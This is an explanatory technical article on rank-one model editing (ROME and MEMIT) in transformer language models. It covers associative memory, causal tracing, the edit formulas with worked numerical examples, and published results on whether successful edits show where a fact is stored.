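# Rank-one model editing and the localization of knowledge in weight components

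## What does it mean to say that a fact is stored in a weight matrix?

Rank-one model editing changes a single fact in a trained language model by adding a rank-one matrix, the product of one column of numbers and one row of numbers, to one of the model's weight matrices. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known version, ROME, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, and used it to make a model continue text as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. They also took the success of such edits as evidence of where the model had stored the original fact. Researchers dispute whether an edit can provide that kind of evidence. The dispute also matters for stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), a newer method that splits trained weight matrices into rank-one pieces intended to correspond to the model's mechanisms.

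### Where a transformer could keep a fact

The models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, after each token, a probability for every possible next token. At each token position it maintains a vector, typically a list of a thousand or more numbers, to which every layer adds its output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attention layers move information between positions, so that something computed at "Needle" can reach the end of the sentence; in GPT-style models it travels only from earlier tokens to later ones. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, also known as feed-forward layers) work on each position separately. If h is the vector at one position, a the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP, then one layer of the network computes

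h_new = h + a + m, where m = W σ(U γ(h + a)).

Here γ rescales its input to a standard size. The up-projection U maps the result to a vector of hidden activations, which is usually four times as long, as *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The nonlinearity σ acts on each hidden activation separately. A common choice is ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The down-projection W maps the hidden vector back to the width of the residual stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, which is one reason to look for facts there.

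### Fact triples and CounterFact

To test a model for a fact, researchers write the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle). They then prompt the model with the subject and relation and check whether it produces the object. The order of subject and object matters. Meng and colleagues report that editing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

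Their dataset, CounterFact, contains 21,919 records, and each record requests one false change. Record 1067 moves a university from Ankara to Glasgow:

| Part of the record | Prompt | Wanted after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Statement to rewrite | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow (in truth, Ankara) |
| Paraphrase | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Neighbouring subject | Turkish Historical Society is headquartered in | Ankara, as before |
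| Open-ended prompt | One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating | text that fits Glasgow |

The targets are false because earlier benchmarks often asked for answers that the model already assigned a high probability, and producing those answers is weak evidence that an editing method works. The neighbouring subjects are real entities that share the relation and the true object with the edited subject. Meng and colleagues chose them because the model's internal representations of them should be close to that of the edited subject, so a careless edit is most likely to affect them.

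An edit counts as a success on the rewritten statement and its paraphrases if the model gives the false object a higher probability than the true one, and on the neighbouring prompts if the true object is more probable. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, already gives the false object the higher probability in 22.2% of the records and the true object the higher probability on 78.1% of the neighbouring prompts, so the unedited model already gets some of these facts wrong.

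### Outer products and associative memory

The product of a column and a row is an outer product, and it fills a whole matrix:

```
[1]                 [3  0  1]
[2]  ×  [3  0  1] = [6  0  2]
```

Every row of the result is a multiple of (3, 0, 1) and every column is a multiple of (1, 2). The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it, so this one has rank one. To act on an input, the matrix takes the input's dot product with (3, 0, 1), multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and then multiplies (1, 2) by that number. For the input (1, 5, 2), the dot product is 3 + 0 + 2 = 5, so the output is (5, 10). The row (3, 0, 1) is the read direction and the column (1, 2) is the write direction. An input at right angles to the read direction gives an output of zero, however large the input is.

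A matrix of rank two or more can always be written as a sum of outer products in more than one way. For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix equals the outer product of (1, 0) with itself plus that of (0, 1) with itself. It also equals half the outer product of (1, 1) with itself plus half that of (1, −1) with itself. The matrix alone gives no reason to prefer one sum over the other, so saying that a trained matrix "consists of" particular rank-one parts requires some further criterion.

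Sums of outer products can serve as a memory. Kohonen (1972), in *Correlation Matrix Memories*, stored pairs of vectors, a key k and a value v, by adding up their outer products:

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

(The raised T turns a column into a row.) To recall the first value, multiply W by the first key:

W k₁ = v₁(k₁·k₁) + v₂(k₂·k₁) + …

If the keys are orthonormal (each has length one and any two are at right angles), the first dot product is 1, all the others are 0, and the matrix returns v₁ exactly. If the keys overlap, the output also includes portions of the other values, which Kohonen called crosstalk. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) reached the same rule from a model of neurons in which each connection changes in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends.

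Suppose "Seattle" has key (1, 0) and value (2, 1), and "Paris" has key (0, 1) and value (0, 3). The memory returns both values exactly. Now let the Paris key be (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one but has a dot product of 0.6 with the Seattle key. The Seattle key now returns (2, 1) + 0.6 × (0, 3) = (2, 2.8), which is not close to either stored value.

Kohonen (1973) showed that recall can be perfect even when the keys are only linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), provided that one solves for the matrix instead of adding up the pairs. In the example, the solution has rows (2, −1.5) and (1, 3), and it returns both values exactly. However, the read directions are no longer the keys. The direction that retrieves Seattle is (1, −0.75) instead of (1, 0), because it must be at right angles to the key for Paris. The direction that retrieves one item therefore depends on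 what else is stored in the matrix.

An item also does not occupy particular entries of such a matrix. Kohonen simulated a randomly wired, incomplete version with 4,000 memory elements for patterns of 140 points. He superimposed two patterns in it and then recalled each from a partial cue. A memory like this clearly holds the first pattern, but not in any one weight that we could point to.

### MLP layers as memories

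Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) applied this vocabulary to transformers in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, treating each hidden unit of an MLP layer as one memory. The unit's key is the row of the up-projection that determines how strongly the unit responds. Its value is the column of the down-projection that the unit adds to the output in proportion to its response.

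Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model with 4,096 hidden units per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen units, they retrieved the 25 training-set fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows for one unit in layer 16. The evidence about the values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of next tokens and compared its top token with the one that followed the fragment that activated the unit most. The match rate was near zero in layers 1 to 10 and reached about 3.5% in the higher layers, which is far above chance (0.0004%) but still a small minority of units.

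A single unit also seldom determines a layer's output by itself. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any individual unit. If such a layer stores a fact, it probably does so in a combination of units.

Meng and colleagues took roughly this view, modelling the down-projection W as one linear associative memory of Kohonen's kind. In their usage, which the editing literature follows, the key is the entire hidden vector that W receives when the model processes a subject, and the value is the entire vector that W returns. Their view is algebraically closer to Geva's than it seems. In Geva's view, W is also a sum of outer products, and the keys are orthonormal because each has a single 1, at the position of its own hidden unit. Meng's keys and values decompose the same matrix differently.

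Calling a weight matrix a "memory" doesn't establish much, because any linear operation can act as a key-value store, as Meng and colleagues themselves observe. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value system built from its training examples. This description fits a layer that has learned grammar as well as one that has learned capital cities. It gives a reason to try writing a fact into a layer as a key and a value, but it doesn't settle whether training stored the fact that way.

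A layer with 4,096 hidden units can hold at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal keys. CounterFact alone names 20,391 subjects, so their keys would have to overlap if one layer had to recognise them all. Perfect orthogonality may not be necessary, though. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a transformer whose MLP is replaced by one sum of outer products, and the sum works as a lookup table because the token vectors are nearly orthogonal.

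Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. A feature here is some property of the input, such as "is written in French", that the network represents as a direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks and cautioned that it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define it more strictly: the feature directions overlap, and a single decoder of a specified type can still recover each feature to within a stated error. The overlap causes interference, which is the same thing as Kohonen's crosstalk. Interference does less harm when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are present at once. Two sufficiently rare features can share one dimension and a ReLU decoder will recover both almost perfectly, whereas any linear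 decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Interference also affects editing, because a rank-one change alters the output for every key that is not at right angles to its read direction, and in a layer that represents many features, that may be a great many keys.

### Three meanings of "the fact is here"

With this much in place, the sentence "the fact is stored in this layer" turns out to have at least three readings.

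Saying that a fact is stored in a weight matrix may mean that the activations there carry the fact. For example, copying the hidden state at the last token of "Space Needle" after some middle layer into a run where the subject has been scrambled makes the model predict "Seattle" again. This result concerns one vector on one input, and earlier weights may have produced that vector. Weaker evidence is also common, such as a successful probe (a classifier trained to detect a property in the activations). Shi and colleagues place this near the bottom of their six levels for grading claims about features, because a network need not use what a probe can detect.

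Or it may mean that the weights are needed to produce the fact, so that if they are removed or scaled down, the model no longer outputs "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location. But weights can be needed without storing the fact. Weights that help to process every name are needed for the Space Needle too, even if they contain nothing about Seattle. Removing weights can also fail to reveal where a fact is stored. If two layers can each supply the answer alone, removing either one changes nothing, and neither would be identified as storing the fact.

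In the reading closest to ROME, saying that a fact is stored in a weight matrix means that changing the matrix can replace the fact. After the edit, the model answers "Paris" instead of "Seattle", even when the question is paraphrased, and its answers about neighbouring landmarks don't change. Meng and colleagues treated this as confirmation of storage, and on their project page they describe individual memories as "rank-one slices of parameter space". But a successful edit isn't enough to show that the matrix stored the original fact. The residual stream is a sum, so a layer that contributed nothing to "Seattle" might still add a vector large enough to outweigh it.

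*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit at a chosen component does not by itself show that edits work better where localization is stronger, that the component was necessary, or that editing elsewhere would not have worked better. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, addressed the last point by searching for the best possible edit at a given location. They found that optimal edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the full model. Their edits change internal representations rather than weights, so the result does not transfer directly to ROME, but it does mean we can't presume that a successful edit has found the right location. Experiments have to establish whether the same MLP weights carry a fact, are needed to recall it, and can be edited to replace it. The first experiments measured where a fact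 is carried.

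## How does causal tracing decide where a fact is?

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find where a model carries a fact. They corrupted the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gave the right answer, restored one part of the model's original internal state, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

### Three runs of one prompt

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* contains a worked example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the model GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

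In the clean run, the model processes the unaltered prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researchers save the hidden states, which are the residual stream vectors at every token position after every layer. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens (the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer) and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. The words "is in the city of" still indicate that a city should follow, but the model can no longer identify the landmark, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.

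The third run, corrupted with restoration, starts from the same noised embeddings. At one position and one layer, for example at "le" (the last token of "Needle") after layer 15, the researchers overwrite the hidden state with the one they saved from the clean run. The layers above then compute as usual. The other subject tokens remain corrupted, so if "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector must have contained enough about the Space Needle for the later layers to produce the answer. The tracing effect of that state is

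tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, state restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject).

In this example, a full recovery would be 0.923 − 0.001 = 0.922, and restoring a state would recover half of that if it raised the probability to 0.462. Repeating the third run for every position and layer gives a map of effects over the whole network. Restoring the last layer's vector at the last token must bring back the original answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

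The method also needs a model that can do the task. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, traced judgments of whether statements such as "soil absorbs oil" are plausible. GPT-2 models without further training performed poorly on these judgments, and their traces showed no pattern. After fine-tuning on the task, clear patterns appeared at the subject, verb and object, depending on which the researchers corrupted. Fine-tuning also changed the weights, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it created the patterns or only made them measurable.

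### The averages in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completes correctly. The correct object had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, a drop that they give as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored whole hidden states, and separately the outputs of only the MLP or only the attention layers:

| What they restored | Position | Layer | Average tracing effect (percentage points) |
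|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | Centred on 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last subject token | Highest value there | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | Centred on 32 | 8.0 |

Causal tracing found strong effects at two sites. The late site, at the last token in the upper layers, was expected because the model predicts the answer from that position. The new finding was an early site at the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there recovered almost half of the lost probability, many layers before the model makes its prediction, and MLP outputs accounted for far more of the recovery than attention outputs did.

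The state at layer 15 recovers 47% of the total effect and the final state recovers 100%, because the information passes through both. Adding effects along one route counts the same information several times, so these percentages can't be treated as separate shares of a fact.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLP layers at the early site contribute to the effect or merely lie near it. They again restored a clean hidden state at the last subject token, but froze all MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. If the effect of a restored state depends on what later MLP layers compute from it, freezing them should remove the effect. It did so for states in the lowest layers but made little difference for states in higher layers, which suggests that the MLP layers had already made their contribution by then. Freezing the attention outputs instead produced no such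 transition.

Based on these results, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that middle MLP layers receive a representation of the subject and add properties of the subject to the residual stream. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated result to the last token. The paper also conjectures that any one of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. If so, a fact whose causal trace peaks at layer 15 could also be stored in another middle layer.

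GPT-J and the larger, 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX gave similar average maps, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token mattered more than in GPT-2. The researchers suggested that attention weights might play a larger part in storing facts in these two models.

### Noise or another landmark

The experimenter chooses how much noise to add. Meng and colleagues used three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and averaged each trace over ten random draws of noise. With only one standard deviation, the corrupted run differed so little from the clean run that the effects of individual states were hard to see. Other noise distributions gave smaller effects that were still large enough to trace, and corrupting one additional token after the subject gave broadly similar results. Published noise levels vary even for the same model. Meng and colleagues list 0.025 for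 GPT-J, whereas *Does Localization Inform Editing?* lists 0.094.

All of these variants corrupt the subject with noise. Causal tracing is the version of activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) that uses noise. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with replacing the subject with another of the same kind and token length, such as the Kinkakuji Temple (in Kyoto) for the Eiffel Tower. They assembled 145 such pairs of prompts and, in GPT-2 XL, restored MLP outputs at the last subject token. They found the familiar peak around layer 16 with noise, but it hardly stood out with replacement. Across the window sizes they tried, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

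Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never encountered in training, so that its components stop working normally. Their evidence comes from a different task and a much smaller model, GPT-2 small. The task is to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Certain attention heads do this by attending to the correct name and copying it. On clean prompts, these heads gave the correct name an average attention of 0.58. When noise was added to the repeated name, they divided their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the earlier heads that direct their attention recovered the answer fully when the corruption was a replaced name, but only about half of it when the corruption was noise.

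Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that the peaks found with noise are illusory. Noise doesn't always produce the sharper peak, since on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the results with replacement were up to four times as concentrated. The two corruptions may also measure partly different things. After replacement, the corrupted run still contains the information that the subject is a famous landmark, so restoration only has to supply which one, whereas after noise it may have to supply both. A peak that appears only with noise could therefore come from recognizing what kind of thing the subject is, not from recalling its city.

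The result also depends on how recovery is measured. Suppose only two answers are possible and restoring a state multiplies the odds of the correct one by ten. This raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.91, but a probability of 0.001 only to 0.01. The logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one, increases by the same amount in both cases. Zhang and Nanda recommend it over probability. The prominence of the last subject token depends partly on this choice. When noise was used for corruption, the effects at that token, summed over all layers, were 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 0.77 times when measured by logit difference.

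### Restoring several layers at once

The MLP and attention rows in the table come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, because Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of one MLP or attention layer generally had a negligible effect. They plotted each result near the middle of its window, so the value at layer 17 describes layers 13 to 22 jointly. Only the hidden-state row involves a single vector.

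Wider windows unsurprisingly give larger effects, since they restore more layers. Zhang and Nanda tested whether the increase is just the sum of the single-layer effects. They restored each MLP layer separately, summed the effects over a window, and compared the sum with the effect of restoring the same layers together. In the setting closest to the original one, the peak effect of restoring layers together was 1.40 times the peak of the summed effects for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring layers one at a time produced only a weak peak, at layer 15.

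They offer two explanations for the effect of restoring a window of layers. The layers may jointly perform a computation that none of them performs alone, in which case the effect is real. Or restoring all of them may keep corrupted information from re-entering between layers, which would inflate the effect. In either case, the effect comes from restoring the whole window, so it gives no reason to single out the middle layer.

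Windows also distort the results near the first and last layers. A ten-layer window centred on layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but one centred on layer 1 covers only about half as many, because there are no layers below it. This favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4. When *Does Localization Inform Editing?* repeated the traces of GPT-J with narrower windows, the peaks of individual facts moved towards the first and last layers.

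### Individual facts and rephrasings

An average over 1,000 facts can have a clear peak even if many of the facts do not. In Meng and colleagues' data, restoring MLP outputs at the best fixed location raised the correct answer's average probability to 15.0%. Choosing the best location separately for each prompt raised it to 23.6%, close to the original 27.0%. Some of that gain comes from selection, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to overestimate the true value. But the gain is large enough to suggest that the best location also varies considerably between facts.

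The decisive token varies between individual traces. For the Tokyo headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, it was "Mitsubishi", and the last token, "Electric", mattered little. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which suggests that the prediction was partly a guess based on the French title. In another case, no state within the subject was decisive, and the prediction that a musician played the piano seemed to come from the word "performing" elsewhere in the prompt. Causal tracing cannot measure the effect of such a word, because the word is intact in both the corrupted and the restored run and its contribution largely cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

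The variation across layers is just as wide. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and recorded the layer where the effect peaked for each. Many peaks fell in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, away from the early-to-middle layers where the average effect is highest. Only 74 of the facts counted as concentrated, meaning that at most three layers besides the peak layer reached half of the peak effect.

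The traced layer can even change when the fact stays the same. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, present an interactive tool for tracing and editing, and they used it to trace several phrasings of one fact in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer of the strongest trace |
|---|---|
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |

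Causal tracing gave layers 14 and 18 for two differently phrased prompts about the Space Needle. The evidence comes from only a handful of prompts, and Benz and colleagues say firm conclusions would require a thorough study. They also note that the results tended to fall in the same general region of the model. If the pattern holds, it would support using tracing to find a broad range of layers, but not a single layer.

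### From activations to weights

All three runs use the same weights, and rephrasing a prompt doesn't change them either. If the strongest trace moves from layer 12 to layer 20 when the prompt is rephrased, the fact cannot have moved. The information took a different route through the activations. The weights might hold the fact in several layers, with different phrasings drawing on different ones, or they might hold it in one place while the trace responds to something else that the phrasing affects. A trace alone cannot show which is true.

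The same gap exists for one prompt, because earlier weights may have produced the restored vector. Restoring only an MLP layer's output is more specific, but that output also depends on the layer's input. Suppose the middle MLP layers assemble "Space", "Need" and "le" into a representation of a particular landmark, and a later component uses that representation to retrieve "Seattle". Restoring the MLP outputs would bring back the answer, and freezing them would block it, even though none of those layers stores the city.

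Causal tracing measures where the activations carry information the model can use to produce the answer. It is a further inference that certain weights store the fact. To support this inference, Meng and colleagues changed the weights at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, which they chose because the average MLP effect was centred there.

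## How do rank-one and mass edits write a new fact into the weights?

To change the object of the fact triple (Space Needle, is in the city of, Seattle) to Paris, ROME needs a key that stands for the Space Needle, a value that leads the model to answer "Paris", and a change to one down-projection W that makes W return this value for this key. Meng and colleagues measure the key, search for the value by gradient descent, and calculate the weight change with a formula.

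### The key and the value

The key, k*, is the hidden vector that W receives at the last token of the subject. The words before the subject influence this vector, so Meng and colleagues run the model on several texts that end in the subject and average the results:

k* = (1/N) [k(x₁ + s) + k(x₂ + s) + … + k(x_N + s)]

Here s is the subject, each x is a short random prefix generated by the model, and k(·) is the input to W at the subject's last token. The main text of the paper gives N as 50, but the appendix gives 20. Averaging the keys improved edits slightly, scoring 89.2 on a combined measure out of 100, compared with 86.1 for a key computed from the bare subject. Longer or more numerous prefixes made almost no difference.

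To find the value, v*, they leave all the weights alone and replace the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z. They then adjust z by gradient descent to reduce

L(z) = average over prefixes of −log P_z(Paris | prefix + "The Space Needle is in the city of") + α · KL(P_z ‖ P) for the prompt "The Space Needle is a".

P_z is the model's probabilities when z replaces the output, and P is its normal probabilities. The left-hand term shrinks as "Paris" becomes more likely. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, so the right-hand term penalizes changes in the model's predictions about what kind of thing the Space Needle is. α sets the weight of that penalty. The search runs for at most 20 steps and finds a vector that the later layers turn into "Paris". The search does not depend on how the model had stored "Seattle". A whole edit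 of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

### Fitting the new pair into the matrix

Adding the outer product of v* and k* to W would disturb every other key that overlaps with k*, as in Kohonen's memory. Meng and colleagues therefore look for the change that disturbs the existing keys least. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory, and the columns of V their values. They assume that training left W as the least-squares solution, the matrix with the smallest total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative of this error to zero gives

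WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ.

C is the sum of each key's outer product with itself. Apart from a constant factor, it is the covariance of the keys computed without subtracting their mean, so it is called the uncentred covariance.

The edited matrix W′ should keep the error as small as possible while returning the new value exactly:

minimize ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*.

The standard tool for such a problem is a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector Λ that enforces the constraint. It changes the condition on the derivative to

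W′C = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ.

Subtracting the equation for W leaves (W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, and therefore W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k* = v* gives Λ, and the result is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The change is a single outer product. Its write direction is v* − Wk*, the difference between the desired output and W's current output, and its read direction is C⁻¹k*.

The subtraction also removes V, which is convenient because nobody can observe the values a trained layer is supposed to hold. Only C remains, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 hidden vectors the model produces while processing Wikipedia articles. They sample from all tokens, not just names. C⁻¹ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the constant factor in C cancels.

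The derivation does not depend on the assumption about training, and it works for any matrix W, including one that stores no facts. If V is defined as the outputs W currently returns for the keys K, then W has zero error and is optimal by definition. The same formula follows, and it now gives the change that moves the existing outputs least in total squared distance. Because only the total is minimized, the output for a rare name can still change a lot if its key lies along the read direction, since that name hardly contributes to the average over Wikipedia.

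### An example with two keys

Let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every input unchanged, and let the stored keys be a = (1, 1) and b = (1, 0). We want to move b's value from (1, 0) to (1, 2) without affecting a. Adding the outer products of the two keys with themselves gives

```
C = [2  1]      C⁻¹ = [ 1  -1]
    [1  1]            [-1   2]
```

The read direction is C⁻¹b = (1, −1), and bᵀC⁻¹b = 1. The write direction is (1, 2) − (1, 0) = (0, 2). ROME's change is therefore

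```
[0]               [0   0]
[2]  ×  [1  -1] = [2  -2]
```

Someone who ignored C, treating it as the identity, would use b itself as the read direction and add [[0, 0], [2, 0]] instead. Both changes give b its new value, but only one of them leaves a intact:

| Matrix | Output for b | Output for a |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Edited with C | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Edited without C | (1, 2) | (1, 3) |

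As in Kohonen's exact solution, the read direction (1, −1) is at right angles to the other key, a, rather than along the edited fact's own key, b.

A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so an edit usually can't leave the outputs for all the other keys unchanged. Suppose the memory also holds c = (0, 1). C becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the formula now adds [[0, 0], [2, −1]]. The edited key b still returns exactly (1, 2), but a returns (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), and c returns (0, 0) instead of (0, 1). Any change that gives b its new value must alter the output for a or c, and the least-squares solution spreads the error across both.

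### ROME compared with fine-tuning

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact records with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J, making each edit separately on the original model. They compared it with two forms of fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning trains the down-projection of one layer until the model gives the new object. Constrained fine-tuning does the same but keeps every weight within a small fixed distance of its original value. The table gives percentage success rates on the edited statements (efficacy), paraphrases of them, and statements about neighbouring subjects.

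| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
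| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Every method can make a model repeat the new statement. But plain fine-tuning also makes the model give the new object for subjects that resemble the edited one, and constrained fine-tuning fails on about half of the paraphrases. ROME does well on both similar subjects and paraphrases, which is the main result in its favour.

These percentages only reflect which of two objects is more likely, not by how much. The edit is weaker on paraphrases. In GPT-2 XL, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the rewritten statement, but by 62.7 points on paraphrases.

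Generated text shows similar results. After an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, and it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy, as it had before the edit. But after an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. The KL term is supposed to prevent this kind of change, which Meng and colleagues call essence drift, but it didn't here. They also asked 15 volunteers to compare text from ROME and constrained fine-tuning for 50 edits. The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to judge it more fluent.

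### The layer sweep

Meng and colleagues made their main edits at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, but they also tried ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits at the last subject token worked best, and those at earlier or later tokens did poorly on paraphrases, neighbours or both. At the last subject token, edits in the middle layers did best on both, and performance on paraphrases peaked at layer 18. The average causal traces had pointed to the same region, and the researchers concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores factual associations.

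The sweep supports the claim that, on average, ROME edits work better in the middle layers, where tracing effects are also larger. It does not test whether a particular fact is easiest to edit in the layer where its trace is strongest. The best layer also depends on the editing method. For fine-tuning, Meng and colleagues searched for the best layer and chose layer 1 of GPT-2 XL (counting from 0) for the plain version and layer 0 for the constrained version. In GPT-J, they chose layers 21 and 0, respectively. If the success of an edit showed where a fact is stored, these choices would contradict the ROME sweep.

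Meng and colleagues also edited the attention weights of layer 33, near the late site in the traces, for comparison. They report on their project page that these edits changed the target statement reasonably well but failed completely to generalize. However, they made these edits with constrained fine-tuning, which also generalized poorly on MLP weights, so we can't tell how much of the failure came from the location and how much from the method.

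### Writing thousands of facts with MEMIT

ROME can change many facts only by editing them one after another, with each edit starting from the matrix the previous one left. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues developed MEMIT to write a batch of facts at once (*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, 2022). *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent methods that locate a fact and then edit it.

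Let K₀ and M₀ hold the existing keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ those of u new facts. ROME treats its new pair as a constraint. MEMIT instead puts old and new pairs into one least-squares problem:

minimize ‖W′K₀ − M₀‖² + ‖W′K₁ − M₁‖².

With C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ and W′ = W + Δ, the condition for the minimum is

(W + Δ)(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = M₀K₀ᵀ + M₁K₁ᵀ.

The old weights satisfy WC₀ = M₀K₀ᵀ. Subtracting this leaves Δ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ) = (M₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ. Writing R for M₁ − WK₁, the errors that the old weights make on the new facts, we get

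Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The product RK₁ᵀ is a sum of u outer products, one for each fact, so the rank of Δ is at most u. The rank also can't exceed the number of rows in the matrix, which is 4,096 in GPT-J, so a batch of 10,000 facts can produce a Δ of full rank. We can still write Δ as a sum of outer products, one per fact, but the inverse contains all the new keys, so the read direction for each fact depends on the rest of the batch.

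In MEMIT, the scale of C₀ matters because it sets how much the old memories count against the new ones. Meng and colleagues multiply the average outer product of sampled keys by a factor λ, typically 15,000. With a single new fact, MEMIT uses the same read direction as ROME but moves the output only a fraction q/(1 + q) of the way to the new value, where q = k*ᵀC₀⁻¹k*. In the two-key example, q = 1, so MEMIT would move b's value only halfway, to (1, 1), because the old value of b still counts as a memory to preserve. This partial move is probably why ROME does better on paraphrases when there are only a few edits, as the researchers suggest.

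MEMIT also divides the change among several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose from causal traces. For each fact, they first use gradient descent to find a hidden state z for the last subject token after layer 8 that makes the model predict the new object. They then work upwards from layer 3, which receives a change intended to close one sixth of the gap between the current state and z. This change alters the keys of the layers above, so they run the model again before changing layer 4 to close one fifth of the remaining gap. They continue in this way up to layer 8, which receives whatever is left. If each layer did exactly what was intended, each would contribute one sixth. The researchers divide the change equally because small changes to the weights are less likely to damage a model, so the even division is not evidence of how the original fact was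 distributed.

With 10,000 CounterFact edits, the results were as follows. The fine-tuning baseline here uses weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No edit | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 |
| GPT-J | ROME, one edit after another | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
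| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | No edit | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 |
| GPT-NeoX | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 |

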